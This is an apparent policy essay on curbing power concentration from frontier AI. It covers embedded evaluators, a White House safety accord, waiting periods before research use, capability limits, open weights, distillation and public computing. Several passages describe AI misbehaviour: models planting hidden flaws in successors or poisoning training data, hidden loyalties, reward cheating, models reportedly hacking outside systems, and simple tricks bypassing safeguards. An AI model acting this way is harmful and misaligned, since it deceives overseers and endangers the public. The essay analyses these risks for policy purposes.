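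Evaluators who read a random sample of staff conversations with an internal model would be unlikely to find misuse by an executive. Suppose that staff hold a million conversations with the model, and that in 20 of them an executive plans something illegal. Evaluators who read 1,000 conversations chosen at random have about a 2% chance of seeing one of the 20. If they instead read a random 200 of that executive's 2,000 conversations, the chance is nearly 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much evaluators would gain from a specific right to review how senior staff use the model.

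Such a review would also require logs that executives cannot edit or switch off, and someone outside management who receives the findings. A redaction clause is another problem, because the people under suspicion may help decide what counts as confidential. The evaluators' right to explain the limits of their assessment gives some protection, since they could say publicly that a company had cut off their access to certain records. The public would get no such warning if the evaluators had never had access to those records.

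Evaluators may also find a problem that management then ignores. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives are accused of neglect rather than deliberate misuse, but in either case a report that reaches only executives may achieve nothing.

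### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", whatever the system's abilities.

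The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

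The controls begin during training, so they would cover even a model that the company never releases. Evaluators can also take their findings to the board committee if executives ignore them. But the committee may have little independence in practice. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors. The accord names dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not misuse by the company's leadership.

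The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The text allows for future "laws or regulations" but does not require them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

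A company that falsely claimed in public to have these controls might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, while one that simply abandoned them would face embarrassment. The accord still seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments.

### A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor

Inspection can reveal what a company does with an internal model, but it does not slow the company down. To do that, Amodei has proposed barring a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build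 their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. It will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training, and this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The rule would reduce the advantage of exclusive access without requiring the company to release anything. Patel would go further and make public release a condition of using the model for research. Under Amodei's plan, the company could still sell the model during the wait. According to the public record, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 45 days before launch. If that was the full period, a 60-day wait would have given customers the model 15 days before OpenAI could use it to build a successor. A 14-day wait would have left OpenAI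 a month of private use.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, likes the idea but doubts it would gain much time. The table combines the group's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Event | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
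| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model. But each wait sets the company back by less than the length of the wait, since research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two analyses do not confirm each other. The figures are highly uncertain and depend on companies following the rule throughout. The estimated delays are still well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had suggested slower progress might provide.

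The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's version is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise the technique before more depends on it. Lifland rates Anthropic's other recent sacrifice, a six-week delay to one training run, lower, estimating that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

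Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the larger plan. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown would probably have to be part of an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without falling behind.

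Mowshowitz objects to the assumption that careful management and moderate caution are enough. Amodei argues that Anthropic's good practices encourage its competitors to match them, in what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages competitors to do the same, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

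The rule would also be difficult to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one and whether an experiment is meant to improve capabilities or safety. Better training methods often improve both. In September, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment of this kind. METR's staff could check Anthropic's 14-day wait by looking at which models Anthropic's researchers use, which would be much simpler than judging whether a model is safe.

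### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would rise over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

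A limit on capability could apply whether or not a company released the model, but it requires an agreed measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token a probability of p_i just before reading it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 10% every time has a perplexity of 10. At 20%, its perplexity is 5. The measure takes little compute to calculate and, unlike other benchmarks, doesn't run out of difficult questions. OpenAI has published figures for its models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

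Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to manipulate, since a company could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at anything else. Relying on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This last problem is serious because such training teaches models to cheat for rewards.

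Lifland favors limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than a system's ability or safety, but a company that found more efficient methods could still advance quickly within the limit. Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off for internal deployment in general. Rules based on what a system does are hard to verify, while simple numerical thresholds are easy to verify but more likely to cover the wrong systems.

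### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Because the suit targets development, it could also apply to models kept in-house.

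California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop a practice that is "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A judge who accepted the whole case could forbid the companies to train models above a certain level. A narrower order might require an independent safety assessment before a company trains a stronger model or uses one internally, and appoint a monitor to check compliance. That would turn part of the White House Accord into a legal duty for these five companies. Developers elsewhere would be free to continue.

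A complete halt is unlikely. Private plaintiffs who use this law normally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that the cost of diverting staff to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss. But California judges have sometimes refused to apply the law when doing so would mean deciding complex economic policy, and the companies will surely argue that legislators should decide the future of AI. They can also point to SB 53, which regulates frontier models in California without banning them.

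The suit could produce useful information even if it fails to stop anything. If the companies fail to get it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, including about models the companies have never released. The companies would probably ask the judge to keep much of this material confidential.

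## Whether wider release would spread power

Inspectors can tell outsiders what a company does with a private model, but the company still controls who can use it. Other remedies would give more people access to the model itself, or to something nearly as good. In December 2026 Patel proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This would amend Amodei's waiting period, during which a company could keep the new model to itself.

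Patel's rule would not require a company to release every model it trains, and the company could take time to build safeguards before a release. The public version could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable was also on sale. Patel expects the rule to expose alignment problems earlier, alert the public and governments, slow the race between companies, and stop the leader from accumulating too much power.

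### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

Patel defends the rule on the grounds that a model too dangerous to sell is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. On this view, a company has to solve every problem it would face before release, and possibly others, before the model works on its successor. For example, if the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they will not catch many agents poisoning the next model's training data together.

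This is only partly right, because the two dangers need different safeguards. The company needs refusals, classifiers and the ability to close accounts to guard against customers who misuse a model. Guarding against a model that itself misbehaves inside a data centre requires secure test environments, limits on what agents can change, and checks on the code and data they produce.

Preventing misuse and preventing sabotage by the model itself are separate problems, and a company can solve one without the other. A perfectly obedient model would do honest research for well-meaning staff, but it would also help a terrorist, so it would be unsafe to sell without strong safeguards. Another model might refuse every question about weapons and still plant a hidden flaw in each successor it helped to train. That model could pass most tests for public release and still be disastrous if the company used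 it for research.

The risk of misuse also depends on the number of users. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in 10,000 and malicious customers send 200,000 such requests a month, 20 get through. The company's own researchers presumably send very few. The company can also monitor a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers, and can tolerate more false alarms when it does. But agents inside the company may be able to reach training code and weights, which no customer can.

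Patel's argument is therefore strongest when the model is hard to contain. Even then, the exception that lets the public version refuse frontier AI research weakens the rule, because customers would never see the model do the work that Patel fears most. Ninety days of public use would probably reveal a lot of reckless or dishonest behaviour, but not sabotage of a training run.

The rule would also give companies a reason to rush their safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take 60 days to build. Under a 90-day wait without a release requirement, a company could start using the model for research on day 90. Under Patel's rule it would have to wait until day 150, and each day cut from the work on safeguards would let the research start a day sooner. A regulator could set a minimum standard for safeguards, but would then have considerable influence over when each company's research could begin.

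If it worked, the rule would mainly spread economic power. Software firms could buy a model before its developer had used it to make a better one, and the leading developer could stop selling its best models only if it also stopped using them for research. But the leading developer would still set the price and decide which customers to cut off. Rivals would also get little help with their own research from a public version that refused research tasks.

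Jeremy Howard of Fast AI suggested a stricter rule in a June thread quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should "ensure your org can't use it". Such a ban would remove the leader's research advantage while it lasted. But Howard was pointing out what he saw as an inconsistency, and would rather open AI research to everyone than slow it down.

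### The debate over open weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that the risks of publishing weights might soon outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. It also argued that developers could achieve many of the aims of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers controlled access.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. They found that most existing studies had not measured this risk properly. One benefit they listed is that when anyone can modify a model, its developer no longer has sole power to decide what it may do.

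The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what else is available, so restricting closed models changes it. If a closed model with the same hacking skills is on general sale, publishing the weights mainly removes the safeguards. If only vetted users can use the closed model, the open-weight one may give attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere, along with defenders whom the developer left out.

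### How far behind open models are

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. This lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is shortest when measured on launch day. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days.

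Other measures mostly show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

Tests of hacking ability give similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models' lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi roughly equalled Mythos 5 on three simulated networks,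 about five months after Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its partners.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, at release in November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, on 3 December | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May | Best available | 4 months on average |
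| General ability, June | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, from November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The shortest estimates of open models' lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

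These comparisons also use closed models that are already on sale. OpenAI had a version of GPT-6 Astra for at least 45 days before launch. Added to Kimi's three-month lag, that puts open-weight users four and a half months behind the developer's own staff. If capability doubles every four months, the staff's model is about 2.2 times as capable as the open-weight one, while the closed model on sale is about 1.7 times as capable.

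Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM series. OpenAI and Google have published smaller ones. After Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, the best US open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Some companies known for openness also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

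### What the holder of the weights gains and lacks

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded. When Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos in June, customers lost access, but anyone running a downloaded model was unaffected. AISI lists other benefits of open weights, including privacy, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that requires the weights. The Stimson Center adds that poorer countries can cheaply adapt open models to their own languages and needs.

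But anyone who has a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model requires eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips cost several hundred thousand dollars.

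Most users would rent chips or pay a hosting company for each request, which can be cheap. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so no host can charge much more than the others.

Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use and alter it much further than the ability to do frontier research with it, because the owners of chips keep their advantage at large scale. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A university could download the same model as a technology company but could not run 10,000 copies of it for four days, as OpenAI did with its agents for the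 Navier–Stokes proof.

### Open models in the hands of attackers

The evidence on misuse is much stronger than it was in 2024. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities.

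When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the change can appear in the browser's public code before users receive the update. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such changes to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A patch can therefore help attackers until users install it, which makes the slow repairs that followed Project Glasswing more worrying.

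The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, described attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nobody has shown that the attacks would have failed without the model, so the marginal risk in this case is unknown.

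Open weights are also useful to defenders, including some who had no access to Mythos. But Anthropic lost its head start within about half a year because another company published a model, and withholding Mythos for longer would not have prevented that.

### Distillation

Distillation spreads a model's abilities without the developer's consent. The copier sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If x_i is a prompt, y_i is the stronger model's answer, and q(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the copier's model gives to that answer, training tries to minimise

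−(1/N) × Σ ln q(y_i | x_i)

over N examples. The copier's model thus learns to find the stronger model's answers unsurprising. Good answers to difficult problems are expensive to get from human experts or by trial and error, so buying them from a better model saves a great deal of money.

The copier still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it, and access to the stronger model. If a developer keeps its model internal, the copier can use only whatever text the model produces for the public. Distillation at first gives the abilities only to the copier, but the public benefits if the copier publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do.

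In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though it can break a developer's terms of service.

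Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch's data provide limited evidence about the role of distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels its GPT-5 estimate as speculative. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, that explains a factor of about 1.7 over the period and leaves a factor of nearly seven. Distillation could account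 for some of this remaining gap, but so could better data or unusually good engineering.

The timing of releases suggests that distillation is hard to stop, or less important than the US official believes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a safeguard against distillation. By Raschka's measure, the best Kimi model was 95 days behind at its summer launch and 64 days behind in November. The gap did not visibly widen, though one company's safeguard is a weak test because copiers can also learn from other developers' models.

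### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

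The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the models have only recently become good enough. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Restrictions on American models may also have helped Chinese ones. In June, while the US government was limiting access to the newest American models, Axios reported that Chinese models held several of the top places on the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, but it attributed the surge to customers trying to cut costs.

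Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the trend with Huawei. American phone carriers bought the Chinese company's cheap network equipment despite an official warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that a model could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without recording where it came from.

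The comparison is useful, but the two kinds of dependence differ. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba cannot switch off the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's American servers, but it can withhold the next version. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

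How much that would hurt depends on the work. A model that summarises customer complaints well today will still do so in two years, but a coding tool that fell a year behind would lose its users. Cursor also has reason to want an alternative to American suppliers, because OpenAI decided in August to stop selling it models. Using a Chinese open model makes Cursor less dependent on those suppliers but more dependent on Chinese developers.

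A more serious worry is that a model could contain hidden behaviour. A company that has the weights can test the model in more ways, but nobody has a reliable method of finding a secret loyalty in a model. American models have this problem too, though American courts and regulators have more power over an American developer.

The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The aim, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is that American users should not have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Without a good American alternative,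 many of these companies would respond to a ban by returning to the developers of closed models, which would increase the concentration that open models had reduced.

### Publicly owned AI

Public computing centres complement open weights by supplying the chips needed to run the models. Several governments already run such centres. Britain's Isambard-AI, which came fully into service in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips for researchers. The European Union plans much larger "gigafactories", partly paid for by private companies, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is still small by the industry's standards, since Anthropic arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips. But a gigafactory could run many copies of an open model, and could train a fairly capable one.

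Governments can also pay for the model. In 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with open weights and documented training data. Researchers can use it to study how training data shape a model's behaviour, which they cannot do with Kimi's weights alone. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so it does little to reduce the frontier developers' lead.

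Konwinski proposes a more ambitious plan, a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments and philanthropists. The plan is based on the internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned. But training a frontier AI model costs billions of dollars each time, while copying a protocol costs almost nothing. Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

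An international laboratory could pool larger budgets. People who propose one often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose 25 member states have one vote each. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory could easily copy the voting rule, but if it also followed the publication rule and released the weights of a model like Mythos, attackers would get them too. If it withheld the weights, its members would have to decide who could use the model, and everyone else would depend on them much as they now depend on Anthropic.

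These projects spread power among researchers and companies only if the people who allocate computing power are independent of the government. Otherwise they move power from company executives to the state. A president who could cut off a university's chips, or reserve the best public model for the security services, would be more dangerous than a company that could do the same, because the president already controls the police and the army. An international laboratory makes it harder for any single leader to take such steps, although the host country could still seize the machines.

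A government can reduce the danger by having scientists allocate computing time, publishing the allocations, and reserving some time for courts, opposition parties and journalists. Keeping private developers as competitors also helps, because a public project seems most dangerous when it is the only source of capable AI.

### The remedies compared

The table includes the remedies above and the main ones from earlier sections. Vetted access falls between keeping a model in-house and releasing it.

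| Remedy | Power it spreads | Risk it raises | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Knowledge of what a company is doing, but no power to stop it | False reassurance, if the evaluators depend on the company | Yes, too easily when the company can end the arrangement |
| Waiting period before research use | None directly; it slows the growth of the leader's advantage | Developers outside the rule catch up | Yes |
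| Vetted access | Economic power, to approved organisations | Favouritism; misuse by a partner | Mostly, if partners have logins and not copies |
| Release for 90 days before research use | Economic power, to customers and competing software firms | Misuse; hurried safeguards | The rule is, but copiers keep what they have distilled |
| Open weights | Economic and research power, to anyone with enough chips; the developer loses its veto | Misuse with no safeguards or monitoring | No |
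| National or EU computing centres | Research power, and some economic power, to users the state selects | Political control over who gets computing power | Yes, since governments can reassign or sell the chips |
| International laboratory | Political power over AI, to the member states | A single gatekeeper and a valuable target for theft | Only with difficulty, once members depend on it |
| Windfall Clause and public wealth funds | Income, with little or no say over access | Governments that profit from AI companies may regulate them less | Funds can sell their shares; a signed clause is binding |
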